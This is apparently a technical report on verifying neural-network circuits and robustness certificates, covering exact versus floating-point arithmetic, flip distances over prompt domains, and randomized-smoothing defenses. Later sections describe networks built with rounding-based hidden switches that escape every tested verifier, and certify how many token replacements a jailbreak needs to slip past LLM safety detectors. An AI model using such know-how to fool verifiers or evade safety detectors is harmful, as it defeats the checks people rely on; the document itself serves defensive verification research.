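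Another option would have been to train a model to have small circuits from the start, as Somani suggested in the first version of the study. Gao and colleagues do this by forcing most weights to zero. This makes the circuits smaller but the model somewhat less capable, though the trade-off is less severe in larger models.

### The 1,280 prompts

The declared domain for the final circuit is the union of the last generation's development and gate prompts for quote closing. It contains 1,280 unique prompts, 640 for each closing quote. A deterministic program generated them without using any model's output, so nobody could have picked prompts that were easy for the model.

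A manifest accompanying the list records hashes of the prompts and of the tokenizer's vocabulary, the identities of the two candidate tokens, the templates covered, the positions of the opening quotes and the range of prompt lengths. The vocabulary matters because a different tokenizer could split the same text into different tokens, which would change the circuit's input.

Somani added the gate prompts to the domain, which left no held-out test. Somani used all 1,280 prompts to select the program, train the remaining weights and verify the result, and makes no claim about performance on unseen prompts. This is legitimate for a proof about a fixed list, but the earlier failures on fresh prompts are a reason to doubt that a perfect result on the list would extend to similar prompts outside it.

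### Building the circuit

Somani replaced the attention head in the quote circuit with a program and trained only the program head's own matrices, which read values from the selected positions and write the result to the residual stream. Somani froze every other parameter, and anyone can use the hashes of these parameters to confirm that they did not change.

This restriction prevents the evasion seen in the small model. Every weight that training could change acts only through the program head's output. If that output is set to zero, then on every possible prompt the rest of the model computes exactly what it did before training, so training cannot have created a new way around the program. The frozen part may already have had its own way of closing quotes, and Somani measured that possibility separately.

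The resulting circuit is a chain with three edges:

embedding → MLP 0 → program head → logits.

MLP 0 is the multilayer perceptron in the model's first layer, a block of LeakyReLU units that processes each position separately. The final residual in this circuit contains the program head's output. In the full model, the other heads and MLPs also add to it. Somani's radii are distances from the circuit's residual to the boundary, so they do not measure how far the full model's residual is from the boundary on the same prompt.

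### Folding one prompt

The verifier handles one prompt at a time. It substitutes the prompt's tokens into the circuit and simplifies until only numbers are left, a procedure called folding. A toy version with two coordinates shows the steps.

Suppose the prompt opens its string with a single quote, whose embedding is (1/2, −1/4), and the program's rule selects the position of the opening quote. The verifier can apply this rule by reading the tokens. The result then depends only on that position.

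MLP 0 comes next. Suppose it has two LeakyReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative inputs by 1/10. For an embedding (a, b), the units receive 2a + b and a + 4b, which here equal 3/4 and −1/2. The verifier computes these inputs as exact fractions, so their signs are certain. The first unit outputs 3/4 and the second outputs −1/20. If an input were exactly zero, the verifier could use either branch, since both would give zero.

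Once the selection and the signs are fixed, the remaining computation is linear. We let the program head double its input, so the final residual is (3/2, −1/10). The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for the single quote and (0, 1) for the double quote, so the logits are 3/2 and −1/10. The circuit correctly predicts the single quote by a margin of 8/5.

To compute the radius, the verifier treats the perturbation η as an unknown. The logits become 3/2 + η₁ and −1/10 + η₂, and the margin becomes 8/5 + η₁ − η₂. The ℓ1 norm of the difference between the unembedding vectors is 2, so the exact ℓ∞ radius is (8/5)/2 = 4/5.

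The perturbation enters after MLP 0 and the program head, so it cannot change any LeakyReLU sign or the program's selection. The affine expression is therefore valid for perturbations of any size, and the verifier does not need to check whether a ball crosses into another affine piece.

The real circuit has 768 coordinates where the toy has two, and each MLP in a standard GPT-2 of this size has 3,072 units. The steps are the same, and none involves a search. To test the implementation, Somani also encoded the whole circuit the older way for eight of the prompts, leaving every intermediate variable and branch condition to the solver. The two methods agreed on all eight. This checks for programming errors on a small sample, and the argument for the other 1,272 prompts rests on the algebra.

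### Results

The circuit passed all four checks:

| Property | Result over the declared domain |
|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | Correct decision on 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | No violation on any of the 1,280 prompts |
| Edge necessity | 640 witnesses for each of the three edges |
| Robustness at ε = 0.01 | Decision stable for all 1,280 prompts |

Invariance adds little once equivalence holds. If the circuit agrees with the reference program everywhere in D, and the program gives related prompts the same answer, then the circuit does too.

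Each edge has 640 witnesses, as expected for a chain. Cutting any edge stops information about the opening quote from reaching the logits, so the circuit should give every prompt the same answer, which is wrong for the 640 prompts in one of the two classes. The count therefore reflects the circuit's layout and the even split between the classes, and does not rank the edges by importance.

The exact radii range from 0.01514986 to 0.03640277, with a median of 0.02260854. The smallest is about 1.5 times the radius of 0.01 that Somani set out to prove. The largest radius is about 2.4 times the smallest, and the margins have the same ratio.

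The standard deviation that replaced LayerNorm's near the output was about 0.303. An ε of 0.01 is about 3 percent of that, and the smallest radius is 5 percent. These percentages give only a rough sense of scale, because they compare a perturbation of the circuit with the spread of values in the full model, whose residual has many more contributions. The 0.01 here is also not directly comparable to the 0.01 in the small model, because the two residuals differ in scale and in number of coordinates.

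The full set of checks took 66.61 seconds. About 16 seconds went to a one-time exact simplification of the circuit and about 51 to folding the 1,280 prompts, or roughly 40 milliseconds per prompt. The comparisons left at the end took no measurable solver time. In the first version of the study, Somani had listed query-key products, BandNorm's branches, model width and prompt length among the reasons verification at this scale was intractable. The program head and the removal of normalisation eliminated the first two, and folding handled the other two with ordinary arithmetic.

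Somani's public release of the code and evidence includes a verification record for each input, the protocols and the hashes of the frozen parameters. The trained model is archived separately, under a hash that identifies the exact version. Readers can use these records to check individual radii as well as the three summary figures.

### What Somani claims

The main claim is about the modified model. Somani replaced its attention function, its activation function and one of its heads, removed its normalisation, and trained the new head's matrices on the same prompts that make up the domain. The study does not verify GPT-2 as OpenAI released it, or even the GPT-2-sized model before Somani added the program head.

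The study also does not claim that the single or double quote would be the model's top choice among all tokens, that the three-edge circuit is the smallest possible, or that the full model has no other mechanism for closing quotes. Whether an edge counts as necessary depends on setting a deleted edge's contribution to zero. Replacing that contribution with its average over the domain, for example, would be a different test and might give a different result for the same edge.

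Somani suggests that the method may extend to ordinary language models with softmax attention, because the verifier never encodes the frozen rest of the model. Nobody has tested this. Softmax in heads outside the circuit would be harmless, but any LayerNorm on the circuit's path would be a problem, since its output usually can't be written as an exact fraction.

The claim also covers only the 1,280 prompts. The solver found a counterexample outside the list, and Somani kept it on record to show the claim's limits.

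## Exact arithmetic and the model that runs

Somani's radii are exact for a copy of the circuit evaluated with fractions. A graphics processor (GPU) running the same circuit uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it rounds the result of almost every operation. Somani states that the proofs apply to the copy that uses fractions, not to the program in PyTorch, the software library that runs the model. An exact radius can still show that the running model makes the same decision if the model's rounding errors are small enough.

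### What rounding does to a sum

Every finite floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so converting a trained weight to a rational number is exact. The exact model and the one that runs can still differ, because floating-point operations round their results. Single precision (FP32) keeps 24 significant binary digits, too few to represent 2²⁴ + 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which evaluates to 0 in FP32 when computed from left to right. The result is 1 in double precision, or in FP32 if the subtraction comes first.

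Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that BF16 rounds 1.00012 to 1. A logit in a GPT-2-sized model is a sum of 768 products, and its last digits depend on the format and the order of the additions. Exact arithmetic with fractions gives the same sum in any order.

Converting the model for the verifier can also introduce errors unrelated to rounding. George and colleagues list wrong padding conventions and attention masks among them. A proof about the converted model is then still valid, but it does not apply to the model that runs.

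### False certificates for linear classifiers

Rounding can make a radius come out too large even when the formula is exact. Jin and colleagues showed this in 2022 for two-class linear classifiers, using the ℓ2 version of the closed formula. They drew the weights, the constant and the input at random between −1 and 1, and computed the radius in ordinary floating point. They then moved the input that distance straight towards the boundary and tried many variations of the move that differed only in the last digits of its coordinates. The attack succeeded if a variation no larger than the computed radius changed the decision, which is impossible in exact arithmetic.

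Jin and colleagues tested 10,000 classifiers for each number of coordinates up to 100. As the number of coordinates grew, the attack's success rate levelled off at about 50 percent. They attribute this to rounding, which raises the computed radius about as often as it lowers it, and only an overestimate makes an attack possible. But the perturbation's size was also calculated with rounding. When they required a guaranteed upper bound on its true size to fall within the radius, the success rate was about 5 percent.

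They repeated the attack on 45 linear classifiers, each trained to tell two handwritten digits apart. It succeeded on up to 23 percent of a classifier's test images by the looser criterion and up to 0.16 percent by the stricter one. For one image, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925, but a perturbation with a computed size of 333.6087764918924 changed the label. This makes the certificate false, although an overestimate this small would rarely matter in practice.

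Rounding error depends on the number of operations and the magnitudes involved, so subtracting a small fixed allowance from every radius would not reliably correct the radii. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier, with inputs in the billions, for which the error in the radius reached the order of 1,000. They propose rounded interval arithmetic instead, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. After every operation it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value always lies between them. The lower end of the final interval is a sound radius. With radii computed this way, none of their attacks on random classifiers succeeded.

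Somani's verifier doesn't need intervals. Computing the ℓ∞ radius takes only sums, products, absolute values and a division, so the radius is rational when the weights are. An ℓ2 radius usually contains an irrational square root, so a program would have to round the radius down at the end.

Other shortcuts in a certifier can inflate radii. Brau and colleagues point to the power method, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant. It approaches the constant from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and makes the radius too large.

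### When the network itself rounds

Even a certifier that makes no arithmetic errors can issue a false certificate if the network rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that computes with fractions. Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested in FP32, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, where the slack in the certifier's conservative lower bounds did not absorb the network's rounding. A search among ordinary images found no false certificates at the much larger radii that people normally use.

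Murray then changed the digit classifier's constants to add a million to every unit of the last hidden layer and cancel the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual radius of 0.3. In FP32, cancelling such large numbers left rounding errors. Murray found nearby images that refuted 24 of the certificates, although the classifier's accuracy had fallen only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. Similar changes to a classifier of colour photographs led to 370 refuted certificates, or 7.9 percent.

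Szász and colleagues deliberately built networks whose behaviour depends on rounding, using sums like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as hidden switches. One network classified digits with 98.11 percent accuracy in double precision and 0.11 percent in FP32. Another had 0.11 percent accuracy when a GPU processed images one at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed ten together. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed the precision-based switch.

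They call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the network as deployed. Somani's proofs are for exact arithmetic. These constructions show why such a proof needs a separate bound on rounding error before it applies to a running model, although there is no reason to suspect a hidden switch in the quote circuit.

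One alternative is to verify the floating-point program directly, but current tools often fail at this. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the verifier ESBMC, in its basic configuration, settled 162 of 912 problems, all correctly, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another verifier, CBMC, gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones.

Murray's approach keeps the proof in exact arithmetic and subtracts a proved bound on the rounding error from the margin. In FP32, this lowered the share of certified test inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of six models, and by 27 points on the colour photographs. In 16-bit floating point, the method certified no test inputs.

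### The same prompt on another run

A language model's rounding errors can also change from one run to the next. Servers usually process several users' prompts together in a batch, and the GPU routines (kernels) may split up a sum differently depending on the batch size. Other users' prompts can therefore affect the last digits of a logit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises a September 2025 finding by Thinking Machines Lab that this is the main reason models give varying answers even when they always choose the highest-scoring token.

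Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 configurations, varying the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. The models always chose the most probable token. For one reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, over 90 percent of the answers diverged between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. The answers tended to diverge where two tokens were nearly tied. At one such point, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run, while in another "know" had 46.64 percent and "have" 46.65 percent.

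These figures overstate the risk for a quote-closing classifier like Somani's, which makes one choice per prompt and is at risk only on prompts with small margins. In a long answer, a near-tie can occur at any of thousands of tokens, and one changed token alters everything after it.

Batch-invariant kernels remove this source of variation. *CoRun* (2026) defines batch invariance as giving a request the same output regardless of its position in the batch or the other requests in it. This is a stronger property than getting the same output each time from an identical batch. Thinking Machines Lab obtained 1,000 identical runs with such kernels, but throughput fell by about 61.5 percent. *LLM-42* (January 2026) described deterministic inference as still largely confined to debugging and verification.

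The overhead has since fallen. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model whose batch-invariant kernels add negligible overhead when generating text. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. Users still need to check that the property holds, since *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found violations in 19 of 83 released kernels and related programs.

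Batch invariance makes rounding errors repeatable, but they can be just as large. The same error could make a batch-invariant model select the wrong quote on every run.

### The transfer condition

To apply an exact result to a running model, we need to know how far rounding can reduce the margin. Let r be the exact final residual and r̂ the one the machine computes. Suppose each coordinate of r̂ differs from that of r by at most e. Computing the logits from r̂ then adds an error of at most d to each logit.

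The difference r̂ − r is a perturbation of ℓ∞ size at most e. As in the derivation of the closed formula, it can reduce the margin of y over a competitor t by at most e‖u_y − u_t‖₁. The last step can lower the logit of y by d and raise that of t by d, which takes away another 2d. Murray makes the same point about this step: the machine rounds the two logits separately, so their errors need not cancel. The computed margin is therefore at least m_t − e‖u_y − u_t‖₁ − 2d, and the decision stands if

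m_t > e‖u_y − u_t‖₁ + 2d for every competitor t.

If the last step were free of error, dividing by the norm would reduce the condition to ρ(x) > e, where ρ(x) is the radius. The final-residual radius applies directly here because rounding errors from all the earlier layers reach the final residual as a perturbation. The certificate covers that perturbation whether it comes from the batch size, the type of GPU or the number format.

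As an example with invented numbers, suppose a classifier has two candidate tokens whose unembedding vectors differ by 40 in the ℓ1 norm, and a prompt has a margin of 0.8, so its exact radius is 0.02. If e is 0.001 and d is 0.005, rounding can reduce the margin by at most 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, so the decision cannot change. In a coarser format, e might be 0.015 and d 0.12. The bound on the reduction is then 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84, which is more than the margin, so the decision is no longer guaranteed even though e is still below the radius. The decision may well stay the same anyway, because the condition assumes that every error is in the worst direction.

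The same argument covers a deliberate perturbation of size ε on top of the rounding, with ε + e in place of e. With two candidates, the running model is therefore safe for every ε below

ρ(x) − e − 2d/‖u_y − u_t‖₁.

In the first invented case this is 0.01875. The bound d must now hold at every perturbed residual in the ball and include any rounding when the machine adds the perturbation, so measuring the error at the unperturbed prompt is not enough. Murray's ℓ2 condition has the same form but subtracts two error terms, one for the original input and one for the perturbed input, because it starts from a margin computed in floating point. Somani's verifier supplies the exact margin, so the first term is unnecessary.

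### Measured and proved errors

The condition is only as reliable as the values of e and d. One can measure them by comparing the running model with a more precise calculation, but only for the prompts and system tested. A proof can cover more cases. In the standard analysis that Murray uses, the rounding error of a sum of n products is at most about n × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. This bound holds for any order of addition, so it covers every batch size.

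For 768 products in FP32, n × u is about 0.00005. If the machine also added in BF16, n × u would be 3, and the bound would be useless. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in FP32, which is much more accurate than adding them in BF16. Murray leaves the analysis of such hardware to future work.

Proving a bound on e is harder because each layer can amplify the error it receives and add its own. Somani's circuit makes this easier, since only MLP 0 and the program head come before the final residual. Murray's theorem would still need an extension, because it assumes activation functions that cause no rounding, and LeakyReLU can round when it multiplies negative inputs by a constant. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural network computations, combines proved rounding bounds with tighter thresholds based on measured errors. This is practical for spotting suspicious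 results, but the measured thresholds don't guarantee a bound on the worst-case error.

### Applying the condition to the 1,280 prompts

Somani compared the candidate logits of the exact circuit with those from PyTorch, and the largest difference was 1.11 × 10⁻⁸. This difference includes the errors from both the residual and the last step, so the decision stands if the margin is greater than twice the difference, or 2.22 × 10⁻⁸.

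The smallest margin in the domain is the smallest radius, about 0.01515, times the ℓ1 norm of the difference between the two quotes' unembedding vectors. It would fall below 2.22 × 10⁻⁸ only if the two vectors differed by less than two billionths per coordinate on average, which is hardly conceivable for two tokens that a trained model distinguishes. The measured error is therefore far too small to change any of the 1,280 decisions.

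But Somani lists this difference among the results that were measured but not verified, and warns that the FP32 checks do not establish equivalence on every hardware path. The figure also does not show how large the difference would be at lower precision. When Somani first folded the normalisation into the neighbouring weights, the models before and after folding appeared to differ greatly because BF16 had rounded them differently, although they were algebraically equivalent. After Somani repeated the folding in double precision and compared the models in FP32, the largest logit difference was 6.58 × 10⁻⁵ and their top tokens always matched.

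The full model's fixed standard deviation near the output is about 0.3. Storing a number of that size in BF16 can introduce an error of about 0.001, or 6 percent of the smallest radius. By this rough estimate, that error alone is tolerable, but errors from MLP 0, the program head and the logits would add to it, and a residual with larger coordinates would have larger errors.

Running the circuit in BF16 with batch-invariant kernels on all 1,280 prompts in the domain would settle every unperturbed decision on that system, because the runs are repeatable. A claim about perturbed residuals would still require proved values of e and d, since no test could cover every perturbation in the ball.

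## Radii counted in prompt edits

Edits to a prompt are discrete, unlike perturbations of the final residual. If the domain is finite, a computer can run the classifier on every edited prompt in it and find the exact number of edits up to which each decision stays the same.

### Flip distance over a declared domain

Flip distances depend on what counts as one edit, which could be replacing one token or switching an optional phrase in a template on or off. Two prompts in D are neighbours if a single edit turns one into the other. The flip distance of a prompt x is the length of the shortest path through D from x to a prompt with a different decision, where each step moves to a neighbour. If no such path exists, the flip distance is infinite.

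Three steps compute it for the whole domain:

1. Run the classifier on every prompt in D and record the decisions.
2. Give flip distance 1 to every prompt that has a neighbour with a different decision.
3. Give flip distance 2 to the unmarked neighbours of those prompts, then 3 to the unmarked neighbours of the new ones, and so on until nothing changes.

The third step is a breadth-first search, which explores a graph in order of distance, starting from all the boundary prompts at once. It works because every neighbour of a prompt that step 2 left unmarked shares that prompt's decision. The shortest route from the prompt to a different decision therefore goes to one of these neighbours and then follows that neighbour's own shortest route, so the prompt's flip distance is one more than the smallest flip distance among its neighbours. This holds for any number of candidate tokens. Prompts that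 the search never reaches have an infinite flip distance.

Computing the radii takes one model run per prompt, plus a search whose time grows with the number of prompts and neighbouring pairs. A template with n on/off slots has 2ⁿ prompts and n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ neighbouring pairs. With 20 slots, there are about a million prompts and ten million pairs, which is little work for a graph search. The model runs take longer, about 12 hours at the 40 milliseconds per prompt that Somani's verifier needed for folding. With 30 slots, they would take about 16 months at the same speed.

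If D contains every combination of slot values, the length of the shortest path between two prompts equals their Hamming distance, because the differing slots can be changed one at a time without leaving D. If some combinations are missing, the shortest path may be longer. Suppose a template has three on/off slots and D contains only 000, 100, 101, 111 and 011. The prompts 000 and 011 differ in two slots, but both prompts halfway between them are missing, so the shortest path inside D goes through the other three prompts and takes four edits.

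Path length is the right measure if every intermediate prompt must also be in D, for example because a system accepts only one edit at a time and checks each result. If someone can submit any prompt in D directly, Hamming distance is the right measure, and each prompt has to be compared with all those that have a different decision. For 1,280 prompts this takes at most 818,560 comparisons, which is trivial. Hamming distance is undefined for edits that insert or delete a token, but path length can handle them as further links between neighbours.

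### A template with four slots

Suppose a template for customer messages has four optional sentences, and the classifier answers "urgent" when at least three of them are present. The 16 prompts fall into five groups:

| Sentences present | Prompts | Decision | Flip distance | Safe edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | not urgent | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | not urgent | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | not urgent | 1 | 0 |
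| 3 | 4 | urgent | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | urgent | 2 | 1 |

Step 2 marks the ten prompts that have two or three sentences, because adding or removing one sentence can change the decision. The search then reaches the five prompts with one or four sentences at distance 2, and the empty prompt at distance 3. The mean flip distance is (10 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 1 × 3)/16 = 23/16 = 1.4375.

For most of these prompts, some single edit changes the label, although the classifier applies a sensible rule without error. A rule that depends on a single slot would score worse, with a flip distance of 1 for all 16 prompts.

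### Why the smallest flip distance is usually 1

D is connected if every prompt in it can be reached from every other by single edits that stay inside D. If D is connected and the classifier gives at least two decisions on it, the smallest flip distance is 1.

To prove this, we follow a path between two prompts with different decisions. The decision must change at some step on the path. The prompts on either side of that step are neighbours with different decisions, so each has a flip distance of 1.

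If D is connected under single edits, every classifier that gives more than one answer on D has at least one prompt where a single edit changes the decision. The smallest radius in prompt edits is therefore the same for all such classifiers, however well trained, which makes it a poor measure of robustness. The smallest last-layer radius does vary from model to model.

A minimum above 1 means that the classifier is constant or that D splits into groups of prompts that no single-token edit connects. These groups may reflect only how someone wrote the list. If every two prompts in D differ in at least five tokens, the Hamming distance from any prompt to one with a different decision is at least five for any model.

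For many tasks, a flip distance of 1 is also what the user wants. For example, changing the opening quote in a quote-closing prompt should change the classifier's decision. A more useful calculation allows only edits that should not matter, such as changes to the contents of the string. If the classifier ignores such edits, every prompt has an infinite flip distance, because no sequence of permitted edits changes the decision. Somani's invariance check establishes this for the 1,280 prompts, but only for edits that produce another prompt in the domain.

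### Prompts outside the domain

A flip distance measured inside D can overstate, but never understate, how safe a prompt is against arbitrary text, because any larger set of prompts contains every path in D and may contain shorter ones. In the customer template, the empty message has a flip distance of 3, but a single sentence outside the template, such as "This is an emergency", might make the classifier answer "urgent".

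The exact flip distance over D is only an upper bound on the flip distance over all possible text, as is the size of a successful attack. Adding prompts to D can reduce an existing prompt's flip distance, but it doesn't change that prompt's last-layer radius.

One way to get a stronger result is to keep D as the list of prompts to assess but search for counterexamples in a larger set. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 639,980 variants with one token replaced. Running a model on all of them is feasible for a short list of prompts. With two tokens replaced, there are about 195 billion variants, too many to enumerate in practice.

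### Compiling a classifier into a circuit

Some classifiers have a structure that makes enumeration unnecessary. The four-slot classifier's output depends only on how many slots are on. It can be drawn as a flowchart that asks about one slot at a time and merges branches when the same remaining answers would always lead to the same output. This flowchart contains six questions. For a rule that requires at least 75 of 100 slots to be on, the flowchart contains 1,950 questions, while the number of prompts is about 10³⁰.

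Such a flowchart is an ordered binary decision diagram. Each path from the top of the diagram to the opposite answer has some number of branches that don't match the input. The smallest such number is the input's flip distance, and computing it takes time proportional to the size of the diagram.

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, applied this idea to neural networks whose inputs and units take only the values 0 and 1. They convert each unit into a logical circuit, connect the circuits, and rearrange the result so that a program can quickly count the inputs that receive a given answer. The conversion is the difficult step because its result can be exponentially large. Without a compact circuit, deciding whether an input withstands a given number of flips is coNP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but there is no known fast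 way to prove that none exists.

Shi and colleagues define the robustness of an input as its Hamming distance to the nearest input with the opposite label, which is its flip distance over the set of all inputs. They define the robustness of a model as the average over all 2ⁿ inputs. To compute this average, they start with the set of all inputs that receive one answer, keep those that stay in the set after any single flip, and then repeat this on the remaining set. This is the same outward search, but it handles whole sets of inputs as logical formulas instead of visiting inputs one by one.

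On the four-slot template, the set of urgent prompts shrinks from 5 to 1 to 0, and the set of other prompts shrinks from 11 to 5 to 1 to 0. A prompt with flip distance d appears in d of these sets, so the set sizes add up to the sum of all flip distances, 5 + 1 + 11 + 5 + 1 = 23.

In their main comparison, Shi and colleagues trained two networks to tell a handwritten 1 from a 2 in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. Their test accuracies were similar, at 98.18 and 96.93 percent, but changing the answer took an average of 11.77 pixel flips in the first network and 3.62 in the second. The most robust input needed 27 flips in the first and 13 in the second. Shi and colleagues computed these averages and maximums exactly, over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, using circuits of 1,298 and 203 nodes.

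Almost all of those images look like random noise. On real test images the averages were 4.47 and 2.61, so the first network was still more robust, but by a much smaller factor. Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, argue that averaging over every possible input is not practically meaningful, and average over a sample instead. That seems right, but they also treat a dataset as a uniform random sample of all inputs. If that were true of the digits, the average on the test images would have been close to 11.77. It is better to treat a dataset as a declared domain with its own average.

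Compilation has been practical only for small networks or coarse weights. When Shi and colleagues compiled a single unit with 256 inputs, weights with two digits of precision were enough to tell 0 from 1 with 98.6 percent accuracy. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. The method also requires binary inputs and units that output 0 or 1, so it does not directly apply to a language model.

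*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) extends the approach to random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. The forests' features can have more than two values, and changing a feature to any other value counts as one edit, much like replacing a token.

Ji and Darwiche first derive a logical condition that explains why a particular input received its answer. In one of their examples, a classifier says that a patient is susceptible to a disease because she is at least 55 and either has blood type A or is overweight. Making an "and" false requires making only one of its parts false, so the number of feature changes needed is the minimum over the parts. Making an "or" false requires making every part false, so the numbers for the parts are added. They can be added because the parts of an "or" never share a feature in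 the conditions that Ji and Darwiche construct. The patient's flip distance is therefore min(1, 1 + 1) = 1, and the feature to change is her age. This calculation takes time proportional to the length of the condition.

Across 19 datasets with between 4 and 34 features, average flip distances ranged from 1.00 to 1.90, so changing one or two features was typically enough to flip a decision. Compiling the forest was the slowest step, taking from half a second to 53 minutes per class, depending on the dataset. A second algorithm lists all the smallest sets of feature changes that flip a decision, so a user can see which features are responsible for a low flip distance.

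### Voting on altered copies

Enumeration and compilation are both infeasible for a large language model on unrestricted text. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by replacing the classifier with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the prompt. The certificate then applies to this voting classifier, not to the original model.

The simplest version hides tokens. Suppose a prompt has N tokens and each copy shows k of them, chosen at random. An attacker replaces R tokens. The probability that a copy hides all R of them is

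q = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A copy that hides all the replaced tokens is identical to the corresponding copy of the original prompt, so it receives the same vote. Only a fraction 1 − q of the votes can change. If p_A is the winner's share of the votes and p_B the runner-up's, the winner can lose at most 1 − q and the runner-up can gain at most 1 − q. The decision is therefore safe if

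p_A − p_B > 2(1 − q).

The certified radius is the largest R that satisfies this condition. If a prompt has 20 tokens, each copy shows five of them, and there are two possible answers, the winning answer needs more than 75 percent of the votes to certify one replacement and more than 94.7 percent to certify two. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify three. Showing only two tokens per copy raises the limit to five replacements, but a classifier given two of the 20 tokens will often be wrong or undecided.

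Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use this scheme to protect chat models. They hide a token by preventing the model from attending to it, always keep the system prompt visible, and train the model to work with tokens hidden. But their condition for a certificate, p_A − p_B > 1 − 2q, is weaker than the one above and is unsound.

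For example, suppose a prompt has 11 tokens and each copy shows one of them. Six tokens lead to a vote for A and five to a vote for B, so A wins by 1/11. Replacing one of the six can reverse the result. Here q is 10/11 and the right-hand side of their condition is −9/11, so the condition wrongly certifies the decision against one replacement. The correct condition requires a lead of more than 2/11, so it does not certify the decision.

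If each copy shows every token, q is 0 and no vote is large enough for a certificate. This is a limit of the method, since even a classifier that always gives the same answer would get no certificate, although its flip distance is infinite. Cheng and colleagues, however, consider it consistent with the fragility of ordinary language models.

A program usually has to estimate the shares p_A and p_B from a random sample of copies. The standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which turns a count of votes into a bound on the true share at a chosen confidence level. For a short prompt, the program can instead run every copy and obtain a certificate without any statistical error. There are only 15,504 ways to show five tokens out of 20, but about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to show 25 out of 100, so sampling is the only option for the longer prompt.

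### Filling the gaps with synonyms

*CluCERT* first uses a language model to shorten the prompt to a fixed number of its most informative tokens. It then replaces the selected words with synonyms instead of hiding them, because gaps make a prompt harder to classify, which can divide the vote and shrink the radius. Finally, it groups the altered copies by meaning and counts only the votes of the largest group.

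With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier and 1,000 copies per prompt, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for short film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for mathematics word problems. Plain masking gave averages of 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same shortened texts. Grouping by meaning accounts for a small part of the gain, since the averages without it were 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05.

These radii rest on more assumptions than those from masking. A masked copy contains no information about the tokens it hides, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so a changed word can still influence the vote. *CluCERT* multiplies the largest possible shift in the votes by a stability factor γ between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ gives a larger radius. The bound on the shift applies to votes before grouping, but an edited prompt produces its own groups, which may differ from those of the original.

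The radius counts changes to the shortened prompt. One edit to the full prompt could lead the language model to select different tokens for the shortened prompt, which may count as several changes. A radius of 3 therefore does not guarantee that the classifier's output stays the same after three edits to the full prompt.

### Certifying a safety detector on 50 prompts

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify detectors that label a request as safe or unsafe. The detectors are ordinary language models instructed to answer in one word. The prompts are 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. For each request, the certificate gives the number of tokens an attacker can replace before the detector might stop flagging it.

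In their masking version, each token independently has a probability β of being masked, with β = 0.1 in the main experiments. Another model fills in the gaps before the detector sees the copy. If an attacker replaces d tokens, a copy masks all of them with probability β^d, so the share of "unsafe" votes after the attack is at least

p_A − (1 − β^d).

For two replaced tokens, this allows the share of "unsafe" votes to fall by 0.99, enough to overturn any majority vote. Chen and colleagues instead have the detector flag a request when the share is at least τ = 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000. They chose this threshold by testing harmless prompts with 100,000 copies each. If no copy of a prompt receives an "unsafe" vote, 0.000046 is the 99 percent upper bound on its true share. Because they set the threshold using these prompts, the test does not give an independent estimate of how often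 the detector would flag harmless requests.

With a million copies per prompt, the average certified radius was 2.00 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o, and between 1.00 and 1.92 for detectors based on three smaller open models. A second version, which replaces tokens with random ones instead of masking them, gave 2.02 for GPT-4o and 1.02 to 1.86 for the others. A third version counts characters instead of tokens. Its average for GPT-4o was 3.84 characters, which isn't directly comparable with the token radii because replacing a single token can change many characters.

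These averages depend strongly on the threshold. Chen and colleagues recalculated them for three of the four models with the votes unchanged:

| Threshold τ | Average radius, masking | Average radius, random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

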